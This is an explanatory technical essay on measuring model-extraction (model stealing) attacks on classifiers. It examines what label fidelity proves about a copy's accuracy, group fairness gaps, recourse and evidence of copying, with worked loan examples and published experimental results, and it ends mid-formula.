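# Label agreement as a measure of model theft: when a high-fidelity copy does not behave like its target

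## What fidelity measures and what a claim of model theft may mean

Model stealing, also called model extraction, is an attack on machine-learning models that their owners keep secret. Many companies keep a model on their own servers and charge customers to send it inputs and receive its predictions. An attacker who sends enough inputs can train a copy on the predictions. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) traces the idea to 2005 work by Lowd and Meek, who recovered the weights of simple linear classifiers. Most of the literature has appeared since 2016, when Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated attacks on several online services. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) found 97 papers with methods for copying a model's behaviour, 47 of them aimed at image classifiers.

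A common measure of success in model theft is fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the copy and the original give the same label. Whether high fidelity proves that somebody has taken the model depends on what "taken" means, and people use the word in several senses.

### How a query-based attack works

For example, a bank might rent out a model for deciding on loan applications. This is the target model, which some papers call the victim, oracle or teacher. An attacker wants a surrogate model, which some papers call the substitute, stolen or extracted model.

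1. The attacker collects inputs. They may be real loan applications, records from some other field, or synthetic data.
2. The attacker sends each input to the target and stores the answer. Some services return only a label, "approve" or "reject". Others add a score, such as a 0.83 probability of repayment, or an explanation of the decision.
3. The attacker trains the surrogate on these pairs of inputs and answers, treating the target's answers as if they were the truth.
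4. The attacker runs both models on a reference set, a collection of inputs kept apart for the comparison, and counts how often the labels match.

In their 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues noted that training on scores generally produces better surrogates than training on labels alone. They also found that most experiments on image classifiers used fewer than 50,000 queries, although attacks that rely on artificial images usually need millions.

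Two formulas cover most of the evaluation. Write t(x) for the label that the target gives to input x, s(x) for the surrogate's label, and yᵢ for the true label of the i-th of N inputs:

accuracy(s) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[s(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

fidelity(s, t) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[s(xᵢ) = t(xᵢ)]

The symbol 1[…] equals one when the statement in the brackets is true and zero otherwise, so each formula gives the number of matches divided by N. One minus fidelity is the disagreement rate. An attacker may not have the true labels needed to compute accuracy, but can compute fidelity on any data by sending the target more queries, because fidelity requires only the target's answers.

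A surrogate's fidelity and accuracy can differ widely. Suppose the right decision is known for ten applicants, and the target gets six right and four wrong. A surrogate that repeats all ten of the target's labels, errors included, has 100% fidelity and 60% accuracy. A surrogate that gets all ten applicants right has 100% accuracy but 60% fidelity, because it disagrees with the target on the four errors. Two models can also be equally accurate and still disagree on most applicants. If a surrogate makes four errors, but on four other applicants, its accuracy equals the target's, yet the two models agree on only two of the ten. Oliynyk and colleagues warned more generally in 2023 that identical average accuracies can be a coincidence.

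The terminology can also be confusing. The same survey lists "extraction accuracy", "similarity" and "agreement" among the names that papers have used for fidelity. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) uses "fidelity" for an R² score, which measures how closely the surrogate's numerical outputs track the target's, so a fidelity of 0.95 in that paper would not mean 95% label agreement.

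### From matching the task to matching the weights

The standard vocabulary for an attacker's goals comes from *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019; USENIX Security Symposium, 2020), which distinguishes four goals of increasing difficulty.

Task accuracy extraction aims for a surrogate that gives the true label as often as possible on the task's typical inputs. It is the easiest goal because the surrogate need not reproduce the target's mistakes and may even outperform the target.

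Fidelity extraction aims for a copy that agrees with its target, including on the target's mistakes. Under the formal definition, the evaluator must choose a distribution of inputs and a rule for when two outputs count as similar. Jagielski and colleagues use label agreement as the rule and leave other rules to future work. Label agreement doesn't account for confidence, so if the target approves an applicant with probability 0.51 and the surrogate approves the same applicant with probability 0.99, the pair counts as a match.

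The choice of distribution matters at least as much. Someone who wants to reproduce the target's decisions on ordinary customers should test the copy on such customers, while someone who wants to fool the target with doctored inputs should test on those. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of attacks that exploit model explanations, point out that a surrogate can have high fidelity on natural data yet miss whole branches of a decision tree, because no natural test input reaches them. They prefer an additional test on points drawn uniformly from the input space when someone claims to have recovered the full function. Fidelity therefore depends on the reference set as well as on the target and the surrogate.

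The goal of functionally equivalent extraction is a surrogate that gives the same output as the target on every possible input, including inputs that no customer would send. Jagielski and colleagues take the output to be the full set of class probabilities. A functionally equivalent surrogate therefore has a fidelity of 100% on any reference set and under any rule of similarity.

Exact extraction would reproduce the architecture and every weight. The taxonomy includes it mainly as a limiting case, since queries alone cannot achieve it for many networks. For example, a ReLU unit passes positive values through and turns negative ones into zero, so doubling its incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. An attacker therefore cannot distinguish the two versions by querying them.

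### Two meanings of "functionally equivalent"

The strict definition, functional equivalence, is hard to verify. A single disagreement refutes it, but no sample of agreements establishes it unless the evaluator knows something about the structure of both models. Jagielski and colleagues prove that testing whether two neural networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard even with full access to the weights, so nobody knows an efficient method for the general case. Simpler models can be easier to compare. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that one can compare two decision trees efficiently by inspecting their leaves, but that comparing a tree with an ensemble of trees is already NP-hard.

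Researchers who extract networks with methods from cryptanalysis use a graded version of functional equivalence. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), two models are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set S if their outputs differ by at most ε on at least a share 1 − δ of S. This matches the strict definition when ε and δ are both zero and S is the whole input space. If ε is zero, S is a reference set and the models output only labels, the condition is simply that fidelity is at least 1 − δ. The term can therefore mean anything from a guarantee over all inputs to an ordinary test score, depending on S and the tolerances. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) stays close to the strict definition by setting δ to zero, which leaves a bound on the largest error.

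NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the phrase "functionally equivalent" much more loosely in its taxonomy of attacks, to describe a model that differs from the original but performs similarly at the prediction task. In the terms above, producing such a model is task accuracy extraction, the easiest goal. But in the next sentence NIST calls the extraction of functionally equivalent models NP-hard, which makes sense only if the phrase has its strict meaning.

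Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) also use "functional equivalence" loosely in *Model Stealing through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, where they argue that fidelity is an insufficient proxy for it. On the strict reading their argument would be trivial, since a surrogate with 95% fidelity disagrees with its target on one input in twenty. Their other phrase, "practically interchangeable", fits their question better. In their experiments, surrogates with similar fidelity could behave differently in ways that matter after deployment.

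Practical interchangeability means that the surrogate can replace the target in a given use without changing the outcomes that matter there. If loan officers review every borderline application by hand, a surrogate that differs from the target only on borderline applications may be good enough for the bank at 90% fidelity. In a fully automatic system, 99% may be too low if the other 1% of decisions affect people with a legal claim to equal treatment.

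### Outcomes that may matter in a loan decision

Two of the outcomes compare groups of applicants. The statistical parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference among people who actually qualify, which for a loan means people who would repay it.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to a bank for a loan, and 50 in each group would repay. The bank's target model has the gaps shown in the first row of the table. Two surrogates each disagree with the target on ten of the 200 applicants, so each has a fidelity of 95%. In both cases, the ten are group B applicants who would repay.

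| Model | Approved, A | Approved, B | Statistical parity gap | Repayers approved, A | Repayers approved, B | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 10 points | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 20 points |
| Surrogate that rejects ten whom the target approves | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 20 points | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 40 points |
| Surrogate that approves ten whom the target rejects | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0 points | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 0 points |

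The numbers are invented and the case is extreme. A particular surrogate's disagreements with its target may well be spread more evenly, and we would have to measure them to find out. But the arithmetic shows that a surrogate with 95% fidelity can double both gaps or remove them.

Another outcome is recourse, a change that a person can make to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Lenders can offer it through a counterfactual explanation, a nearby input on which the model decides differently. Suppose the target rejects an applicant who owes 12,000 dollars but would approve her, all else equal, if she owed 9,000. The counterfactual explanation is her application with the smaller debt, and her recourse is to pay off 3,000 dollars.

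Suppose the surrogate also rejects her, but would approve her only if her debt fell below 7,000 dollars. The two models agree on her actual application, so it counts as a match in the fidelity score. But if she pays off the 3,000 dollars that would get her approved by the target, the surrogate still rejects her. The models disagree on an application she might submit later, and a reference set of existing applications may contain nothing like it. Baltz and colleagues mention altered recourse as a possible consequence of a theft that looks successful when judged by fidelity, though they do not measure it.

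### What "the model was stolen" may assert

An owner who complains of theft may mean that a rival now has a model that does the task as well as the owner's. Jagielski and colleagues reserve the word "theft" for attackers with economic motives of this kind. Testing this claim requires the accuracy of both models on inputs with known true labels; as Oliynyk and colleagues observe in the 2025 review, a surrogate's accuracy means little without the target's for comparison. Fidelity is an unreliable substitute. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied surrogates that imitate neural networks in order to explain them, and in several cases a surrogate with high fidelity predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. His networks predict quantities and he measures fidelity with an R² score, so the result does not apply directly to label agreement, but it is a reason not to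 infer how well a model does the task from how closely it resembles another.

A claim of model theft may instead mean that the surrogate makes the same decisions as the target. Fidelity is the natural measure of this, provided the reference set resembles the people or cases the surrogate will decide on. But fidelity measures only overall agreement, so if the claim also covers who gets approved in each group or what a rejected applicant should do next, it requires separate measurements of the gaps between groups and of recourse.

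Another attacker may want the surrogate for studying the target's weaknesses rather than for running a lending business. Jagielski and colleagues call this reconnaissance, and NIST notes that extraction is often a step toward other attacks. With the surrogate's weights, an attacker can craft adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model changes its answer, and try them on the target. The relevant evidence is transferability, the share of adversarial examples made for the surrogate that also change the target's answer. Researchers have no agreed way to measure it. Across twelve papers that Oliynyk and colleagues compared in 2025, the largest permitted alteration ranged from 0.01 to 0.90, and larger alterations generally make transfer easier.

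The same question arises in benign research that uses an open language model to explain a closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) distinguishes three levels of similarity between models: similar predictions, similar dependence on particular parts of the input, and similar internal mechanisms. Label agreement measures only the first.

Finally, an owner may argue that the likeness itself proves copying. This claim is about the surrogate's origin, not its usefulness. Two banks that train separately on their own repayment records will agree on many applicants just because both models are often right, so a high agreement rate needs a comparison with models that nobody copied from the target. Monitoring and watermarking can give more direct evidence of origin, and Oliynyk and colleagues list both among the defences that detect an attack without preventing it. The owner either watches incoming queries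 for signs of extraction or plants in the target a hidden pattern of answers that an independent model would be unlikely to share. An owner with neither kind of evidence has to rely on the agreement rate and how far it exceeds the rate between unrelated models.

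## Theory: what an agreement rate proves and what it leaves open

A fidelity score comes from a limited number of inputs, but a model gives an output for every possible input. Suppose a loan application has 20 yes-or-no questions, so that 1,048,576 different applications are possible. If an attacker has queried the target on 50,000 of them, any combination of approvals and rejections for the other 998,576 is consistent with the answers received. In statistical terms, those answers do not identify the target, because many different functions fit them.

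Attackers get around this by assuming that the target is simple in some way, and the quality of the copy then depends on whether the assumption holds. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that takes two numbers and separates two classes with a straight line through the origin. An attacker who knows this has only the slope to estimate, and by the paper's count two data points are enough, wherever they lie. If the model keeps that line for ordinary inputs but follows a different line in each of two outer regions, the attacker has five numbers to estimate and needs at least six data points, including some from the ordinary region. The boundary for ordinary inputs has not changed, but answers from the outer regions no longer help to locate it.

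### Networks that are hard to copy or to compare

Jagielski and colleagues construct a family of small neural networks that nobody can copy exactly without an enormous number of queries, even if the target returns its raw numerical outputs instead of labels. Each network is built from blocks of three ReLU units, and a block's combined output is zero unless one input feature lies in a narrow range. A network of k blocks outputs zero except inside a small box, where k features all lie in their ranges at once. If each feature can take p values, the box can be in pᵏ places. A query that misses the box rules out at most one of them, so in the worst case the attacker needs on the order of pᵏ queries. Pixels in ordinary images take 256 values, so with k = 3 the network is nine units wide and the box has about 16.8 million possible places.

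Fidelity is almost useless for judging a copy of such a target. Suppose the target labels inputs "yes" inside the box and "no" elsewhere, while the surrogate labels everything "no". On 10,000 uniformly random inputs, the chance of even one disagreement is about 0.06%, so the surrogate will almost certainly score 100% even though it mislabels every input in the box.

Testing whether two models are functionally equivalent is hard even with the weights of both. Jagielski and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard using the subset-sum problem, which is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. In their proof, one network always outputs zero. The other receives a yes or no for each number on the list, adds up the selected numbers, and outputs something other than zero only if they hit the total. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the total is 11, the two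 networks differ when 3 and 8 are selected. If the total is 12, no selection reaches it, so the networks are functionally equivalent. A fast general test of equivalence would therefore also solve subset sum quickly, and nobody has found a way to do that. With 40 numbers there are about 1.1 trillion selections, and the networks may differ on just one of them.

The remaining hardness result concerns the training process. Jagielski and colleagues take it from work by Das and colleagues on deep networks with random weights. It applies to statistical-query learners, which are algorithms that use only noisy averages over the data. The number of samples such an algorithm needs to learn a random network grows exponentially with the network's depth. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a surrogate, counts as a statistical-query algorithm, so Jagielski and colleagues expect most attacks that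 train a surrogate to face the same difficulty.

All three are worst-case results. They prove that hard networks exist, but not that a bank's loan model is one of them. Trained networks are not random, and few lenders would deploy a model that rejects every applicant outside one tiny box. Jagielski and colleagues also give a practical attack on networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. It searches for inputs at which a single unit switches on, works out that unit's incoming weights from the change in the output's slope, and then solves for the last layer algebraically. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of first-layer weights. But the attack needs very precise numerical outputs, and it assumes that no unit's incoming weights are a combination of the other units' weights. The hard family breaks that assumption because the three units in each block take the same feature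 as input, with the same weight.

Proving functional equivalence matters little for many claims of theft. Shafran and colleagues point out that in their example, neither the owner nor the attacker cares about predictions far from the task. The attacker needs a surrogate that works on the inputs it will receive, and an agreement rate does prove something about how the surrogate behaves on those inputs.

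### What a disagreement rate bounds

We assume for now that the disagreement rate, d, is known exactly for the population in question. When target and surrogate give the same label, they are both right or both wrong. Their accuracies can therefore differ only because of the inputs on which they disagree, and by at most d. If the target is 90% accurate and fidelity is 95%, the surrogate's accuracy must lie between 85% and 95%.

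We can infer much less about fidelity from accuracy. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), the disagreement rate between two models is at least the gap between their error rates and at most the sum of those rates. Two models that are both 90% accurate can therefore have any fidelity from 80% to 100%. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) prove the upper limit and conclude that one has to measure disagreement separately from test accuracy.

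The disagreement rate can be higher within a group than overall. Suppose the models disagree on dN of N people, and a group has pN members. If all the disagreements fall within the group, a share d/p of its members receive a different decision. If d is larger than p, every member can. If all the changes go in one direction, the group's rate of favourable decisions moves by the same amount.

Suppose a surrogate has 95% fidelity to its target on 10,000 people, so the two disagree about 500 of them. Suppose also that all 500 belong to one group of 1,000, and that the target approves 600 of the group's members while the surrogate rejects 500 of those 600. The group's approval rate is then 60% under the target and 10% under the surrogate. Fidelity is 50% inside the group and 100% outside it, which averages out to 95% over all 10,000 people. If the target also approves 60% of the other 9,000 people,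 the statistical parity gap between the group and everyone else is zero for the target and 50 points for the surrogate.

The table gives the bound d/p for other cases, as the largest possible change in a group's rate of favourable decisions.

| Group's share of the population | Fidelity 90% | Fidelity 95% | Fidelity 99% | Fidelity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 points | 10 points | 2 points | 0.2 points |
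| 20% | 50 points | 25 points | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 100 points | 50 points | 10 points | 1 point |
| 5% | 100 points | 100 points | 20 points | 2 points |
| 1% | 100 points | 100 points | 100 points | 10 points |

A group's starting rate can tighten the bound, since a group with 60% approvals can lose at most 60 points and gain at most 40. The bound gives only the largest possible change. If the 500 disagreements fell at random, about 50 would be in the group of 1,000, and its approval rate could move by up to about five points. Studies of demographic groups have measured whether real disagreements cluster. An evaluator who knows which group each person belongs to can also avoid relying on the worst case by computing fidelity within each group, which would reveal the 50% in the example above.

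### Why equal opportunity is harder to protect

The equal opportunity gap depends only on people who truly qualify. If a share b of the group qualifies, those people make up p·b of the whole population, so their approval rate can change by at most d/(p·b), again capped at one.

Suppose 400 of the group's 1,000 members would repay a loan. At 98% fidelity, the copy and the target disagree on 200 of the 10,000 people, so the group's overall approval rate can differ between them by at most 200/1,000, or 20 points. The approval rate among the group's 400 repayers can differ by up to 200/400, or 50 points. At 95% fidelity there are 500 disagreements, more than the number of repayers, so the approval rate among repayers could differ by any amount.

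The surrogate can change equal opportunity even when the group's approval rate stays the same. Suppose it rejects 100 repayers whom the target approves and approves 100 non-repayers whom the target rejects. The group's total number of approvals does not change, but the approval rate among repayers drops by 25 points, again at 98% fidelity.

Fidelity among repayers is also harder to measure. An evaluator can compute fidelity within a group by querying the two models, but computing it among repayers requires knowing who would have repaid, which a lender rarely learns about the people it turned down.

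### The same accuracy with different errors

Fidelity also limits how far the errors of two equally accurate models can differ. Suppose again that there are 10,000 people, and that the labels are binary, both models are 90% accurate, and fidelity is 95%. The models disagree about 500 people, and because there are only two labels, exactly one model is right about each of them. Both models make the same number of errors, so each is right about 250 of these people.

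| | Surrogate right | Surrogate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target right | 8,750 | 250 | 9,000 |
| Target wrong | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The surrogate corrects 250 of the target's 1,000 errors but misjudges 250 people whom the target judged correctly. Its average accuracy is therefore the same as the target's, but a quarter of its errors are new. If those 250 people are creditworthy, the surrogate rejects applicants whom the target would have approved.

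More generally, when both models have error rate e and the labels are binary, the surrogate corrects a share d/(2e) of the target's errors. At 95% fidelity, it corrects one error in eight if both models are 80% accurate. If both are 97.5% accurate, it corrects all of them, so each model makes 250 errors and they have none in common. The same 95% fidelity can therefore mean that the surrogate reproduces most of the target's errors or none of them, depending on how accurate the two models are.

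For this reason, some researchers adjust the disagreement rate for accuracy. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* describes one measure that divides disagreement by one model's error rate, and another that rescales disagreement so that zero is the least the two error rates allow and one is the most. On the second measure, the two models with 97.5% accuracy score one, and the two with 90% accuracy score 0.25.

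Another option is to report joint accuracy, the share of questions that both models answer correctly. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) calls it "correctness agreement" and uses it to compare language models before and after quantization, a kind of compression that stores the weights with less precision. Its motivating example is a model that scores 75% both before and after, although 15% of the questions have gone from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right, so joint accuracy is only 60%. The paper also proves that ordinary accuracy constrains joint accuracy only loosely. If both versions score 60%, joint accuracy can be anything between 20% and 60%. The same arithmetic applies to any pair of models, including a target and its stolen copy.

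With binary labels, joint accuracy equals half of (fidelity + target's accuracy + surrogate's accuracy − 1), so it adds no information to those three numbers. In the table above, it is 87.5%. The formula fails with three or more labels, because both models can be wrong about the same input in different ways. For example, two models with 90% accuracy and 95% fidelity could fail on the same 1,000 inputs but give different wrong labels on 500 of them. Joint accuracy is therefore worth measuring directly for such tasks. Experiments are needed to find out how many errors real surrogates copy.

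### Agreement that requires no copying

Suppose the target approves 95% of applicants. A surrogate that approves everyone has 95% fidelity and can be built without querying the target. It matches all of the target's approvals but none of its rejections, so the score hides a total failure on one of the two labels.

A surrogate that gives everyone the same answer also erases any difference between groups. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) notes that such a model satisfies demographic parity by definition, so its statistical parity gap is zero. If the target's 500 rejections all fell in a group of 1,000, the target would have a gap of 50 points between that group and everyone else, while the surrogate would have no gap despite its 95% fidelity.

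Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists and doctors use to compare human raters, corrects for this kind of agreement. Write p_o for the observed agreement, which here is fidelity. Write p_e for the agreement one would expect if the two models handed out labels independently of each other but kept their overall rates. Then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The expected agreement is the sum, over all labels, of the target's rate for that label times the surrogate's rate. For the surrogate that approves everybody, it is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. Observed agreement is also 0.95, so kappa is zero. If the surrogate instead approves 95% of applicants, still with 95% fidelity, expected agreement is 0.905 and kappa is about 0.47. If both models approve half of all applicants, expected agreement is 0.5, and kappa at the same fidelity is 0.9.

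Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret these values using a model in which one rater copies the other's answer with some fixed probability and otherwise picks a label at random, at the same overall rates as the other rater. They prove that kappa then equals the probability of copying, so a kappa of 0.47 is what one would get from copying 47% of the answers and guessing the rest. This is a model of the agreement, and no real surrogate decides by switching between copying and guessing. When the two raters use the labels at different rates, kappa also depends on that mismatch and no longer equals the copied share.

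Kappa on labels still includes agreement that arises because both models are right. Suppose two banks train models separately on their own records. Half of all applicants qualify, each model is 90% accurate for qualified and unqualified applicants alike, and the models' errors are independent. Both models are right for 81% of applicants and both are wrong for 1%, so they agree on 82%. Kappa is 0.64, even though neither bank copied the other's model.

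*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) addresses this by applying kappa to correctness instead of labels. Its measure, error consistency, compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with the rate expected from their accuracies alone. If the accuracies are a and b, the expected rate is a·b + (1 − a)(1 − b). For the two banks, the expected and observed rates are both 0.82, so error consistency is zero. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that the measure is a rescaled covariance. It is positive when one model tends to fail where the other fails, and zero when their errors are independent.

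The next table shows error consistency for pairs of models with binary labels, again for 10,000 people. The two models in each pair are equally accurate, and every pair has a fidelity of 95%.

| Accuracy of both models | Target's errors | Errors the surrogate corrects | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,000 | 250 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 250 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 500 | 250 | 0.47 |
| 97.5% | 250 | 250 | −0.03 |

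Error consistency gives an owner better evidence of copying than fidelity does. But a suspected copy must score higher than unrelated models do, and they often score well above zero because some inputs are hard for every model. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained the same image classifier five times on the same data, changing only the random elements of training. Each run was about 92% accurate, and pairs of runs disagreed on about 8% of test images. Independent errors would have produced roughly twice as much disagreement. These figures imply an error consistency of at least about 0.48, although neither model had learned from the other's answers. Geirhos and colleagues found that even image networks with different architectures made remarkably consistent errors.

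Error consistency also has weaknesses. Klein and colleagues show that it is undefined when both models are perfect, and always zero when only one is, however good the other. It can't be high when the models' accuracies differ a lot. It also counts two different wrong answers as agreement, which is a problem for tasks with many labels.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) addresses this last problem with a measure for language models called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses each model's probabilities for the possible answers. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same answer if each sampled independently from its probabilities. The correction for chance again depends on how much probability each model gives to the right answer.

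CAPA suits its purpose, which is to study whether models that supervise each other have the same blind spots, but as a test of theft it can give a perfect copy a low score. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and always puts probability 0.9 on one of them, which is right nine times out of ten. A perfect copy of this model scores only 0.39, because two identical models that pick answers at random using these probabilities will still often pick different ones. A better version for checking a copy, which Goel and colleagues also allow, gives the chosen answer probability one and the others zero. A perfect copy then scores one, provided the target makes at least some errors, and for binary tasks the measure reduces to error consistency.

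### How much a limited sample can prove

The bounds on accuracy and on groups use the true disagreement rate in the population. An evaluator usually has only a sample, and perfect agreement on a sample does not prove that the true rate is zero. Suppose target and surrogate agree on all 1,000 inputs in a random sample. If the true disagreement rate were 0.3%, a sample of this size would still have about a 5% chance of containing no disagreement (0.997 to the power of 1,000). The evaluator can therefore rule out rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. As a rule of thumb, this limit is three divided by the number of inputs.

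For a lender with a million applicants, a 0.3% disagreement rate would mean 3,000 applicants get a different decision from the surrogate than from the target. If they all belonged to a group that makes up 1% of applicants, 30% of that group would be affected. A test on 1,000 people that finds no disagreements doesn't rule this out.

Fidelity is also harder to estimate for a group, because a group has fewer members than the full sample. Suppose the models agree on 950 of 1,000 people. The 95% confidence interval for overall fidelity runs from about 93% to 96%, which is precise enough for most purposes. If 50 of those people belong to a minority group and the models agree on 47 of them, group fidelity is 94% in the sample, but the interval runs from about 83% to 99%. The surrogate may therefore change anywhere from one in a hundred to one in six of the group's decisions. An evaluator needs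 about 460 members of the group to estimate a fidelity of around 95% to within two points, and about 1,800 to estimate it to within one point.

Chance-corrected measures are even noisier, because the expected agreement is also an estimate. Geirhos and colleagues warn that the standard binomial interval is only a rough guide for comparing observed with expected agreement. Klein and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample of the same size from the existing pairs of answers, with replacement, and recomputes the score each time to see how much it varies. In their simulations, the 95% interval for error consistency was still about 0.2 wide with 400 inputs. With few inputs and models that are almost always right, the bootstrapped scores were also too low on average. This is a problem when testing a good copy of a good model, because the evidence consists of the few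 inputs on which either model fails.

### When high fidelity does limit harm

The same bounds can also support the use of fidelity as a measure. Suppose an evaluator compares the two models on all 10,000 people whom the surrogate will decide on, and finds ten disagreements. Fidelity is then 99.9%, and the surrogate's accuracy is within 0.1 percentage points of the target's. The two models' approval rates differ by at most one point in any group of 1,000 or more people. Among qualified members, they differ by at most 2.5 points in any group with at least 400 such members. These guarantees hold for any kind of model and any method of training, even if somebody deliberately placed the ten disagreements where they would do the most damage.

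One can also set a limit on the harm and calculate the fidelity that guarantees it. A group's approval rate stays within g points of the target's if d is no larger than g times the group's share of the population. Guaranteeing a two-point limit therefore requires 99.9% fidelity for a group that makes up 5% of applicants, and 99.99% for one that makes up 0.5%. At that level, comparing the two models directly on the group's members is more sensible.

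If a surrogate matches its target on about 3,000 random inputs without a single disagreement, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its fidelity is at least 99.9%. But the inputs have to come from the population on which the surrogate will run. Suppose the reference set left out a region where 5% of the lender's future customers live. Even with 99.9% fidelity on everyone else, the surrogate could disagree with the target on up to 5.1% of all customers, nearly all of them from that region.

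## Copying experiments: which of the target's decisions a surrogate reproduces

Many different surrogates can have the same fidelity score. To narrow the possibilities, researchers have trained surrogates under controlled conditions and checked which of the target's answers they reproduce. Surrogates repeat nearly all of a good target's correct answers but far fewer of its errors. The fidelity score also depends heavily on the reference set.

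### Training surrogates on the same answers

In 2020, Jagielski and colleagues tested how faithful a surrogate can be when the attacker knows exactly how the owner trained the target. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The attacker trained surrogates on the target's answers, sometimes with the same random choices as the target and sometimes with new ones.

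Jagielski and colleagues repeated each run ten times and measured agreement on three reference sets: ordinary test images, adversarial examples made against the target, and images of uniformly random pixels.

| Reference set | Same starting weights and same order | Same order only | Same starting weights only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
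| Random pixels | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

Knowing the random choices made in training hardly improved agreement on test images. Even with the same starting weights and the same order of training examples, the models disagreed on 6.3% of the test images, because graphics processors don't do the arithmetic exactly the same way each time. Agreement was easiest to achieve on the most typical images of each class.

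The reference set affected agreement much more. With neither choice fixed, agreement was 93.4% on test images and 60.2% on random pixels. The models disagreed on about a third of the adversarial examples, which matter to an attacker who wants to study the target's weaknesses.

Later work sometimes treats 93.4% as a general limit. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the highest fidelity the surrogates reached, and uses it to motivate attacks that don't rely on training. But the figure applies to one dataset and one way of training, with models that were about 90% accurate. Jagielski and colleagues themselves got 96.5% on Fashion-MNIST in a preliminary test that gave the attacker extra information about the target's slopes.

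It is also somewhat unclear what the experiment measured. The text describes agreement among the ten surrogates, but the table labels the figures as fidelity. If two surrogates disagree on 6.6% of images, at least one must disagree with the target on each of those images. Their average fidelity is then at most 96.7%, a looser limit than 93.4%.

### Agreement with a target that nobody queried

Another result in the same paper matters more for using fidelity as evidence of copying. The target was an image classifier with 193 million parameters, trained on a billion Instagram images. The attacker had the images from ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. Jagielski and colleagues trained some networks on the target's answers for these images and others on ImageNet's own labels, which required no queries to the target.

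They reported top-5 scores, which are less strict than ordinary accuracy and fidelity. A network is right under top-5 accuracy if the true label is among its five most likely labels, and top-5 fidelity measures agreement with the target in the same way. The table gives top-5 fidelity for the larger of the two architectures they tried.

| Training images | Public labels, no queries | Target's answers |
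|---|---|---|
| About 130,000 | 84.96% | 86.36% |
| About 1.3 million | 95.11% | 96.24% |

On the full set of images, querying the target raised fidelity by only 1.13 percentage points. A network that had never received an answer from the target already agreed with it 95.11% of the time. The best surrogate trained on 130,000 of the target's answers reached only 88.16%, so someone who judged copying by fidelity alone would mistake the network that had never received an answer for the copy.

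A claim of copying therefore needs a baseline with the same architecture and the same amount of training data, since both affect fidelity. Even then, the excess of 1.13 points may partly reflect higher accuracy rather than copied quirks. The surrogate's top-5 accuracy was 0.56 points higher than that of the network trained on public labels, and two models agree more often when both are right more often.

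Jagielski and colleagues also attacked a target that reads house numbers in photographs from the SVHN dataset. An ordinary surrogate trained on 250 of the target's answers had a fidelity of 79.48%. With the same number of answers, a surrogate trained with MixMatch, a method that also learns from unlabelled images, reached 96.38%. The additional 17 points came from photographs that the attacker already had. The target is wrong on 2.64% of test images, so at that rate only about seven of the 250 answers would be errors, too few for the surrogate to have learned much about the target's particular mistakes.

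### The target's correct answers and its errors

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) directly measured how well surrogates copy their targets' errors. They trained three targets on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. One was SimpleNet, with about 5 million parameters. The other two were ResNet-34 networks with about 21 million parameters each, one trained from random weights and the other from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

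The experiments used 180 attack configurations against each target, varying the surrogate's architecture, the source of the images, the number of queries (from 1,000 to 45,000) and how the attacker selected them. The targets returned only labels. The final comparison used 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

More accurate targets generally led to higher fidelity. In the three attacks where the surrogate had the target's architecture and trained on 45,000 of the original images, fidelity was 90.61% for the target with 91.76% accuracy, 93.50% for the one with 93.61%, and 96.84% for the one with 97.14%. These surrogates matched 95% to 98% of the target's correct answers, but only 21% to 51% of its wrong ones.

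Write a for the target's accuracy, c for the share of its correct answers that the surrogate matches, and w for the share of its wrong answers that the surrogate matches. Then

fidelity = a · c + (1 − a) · w

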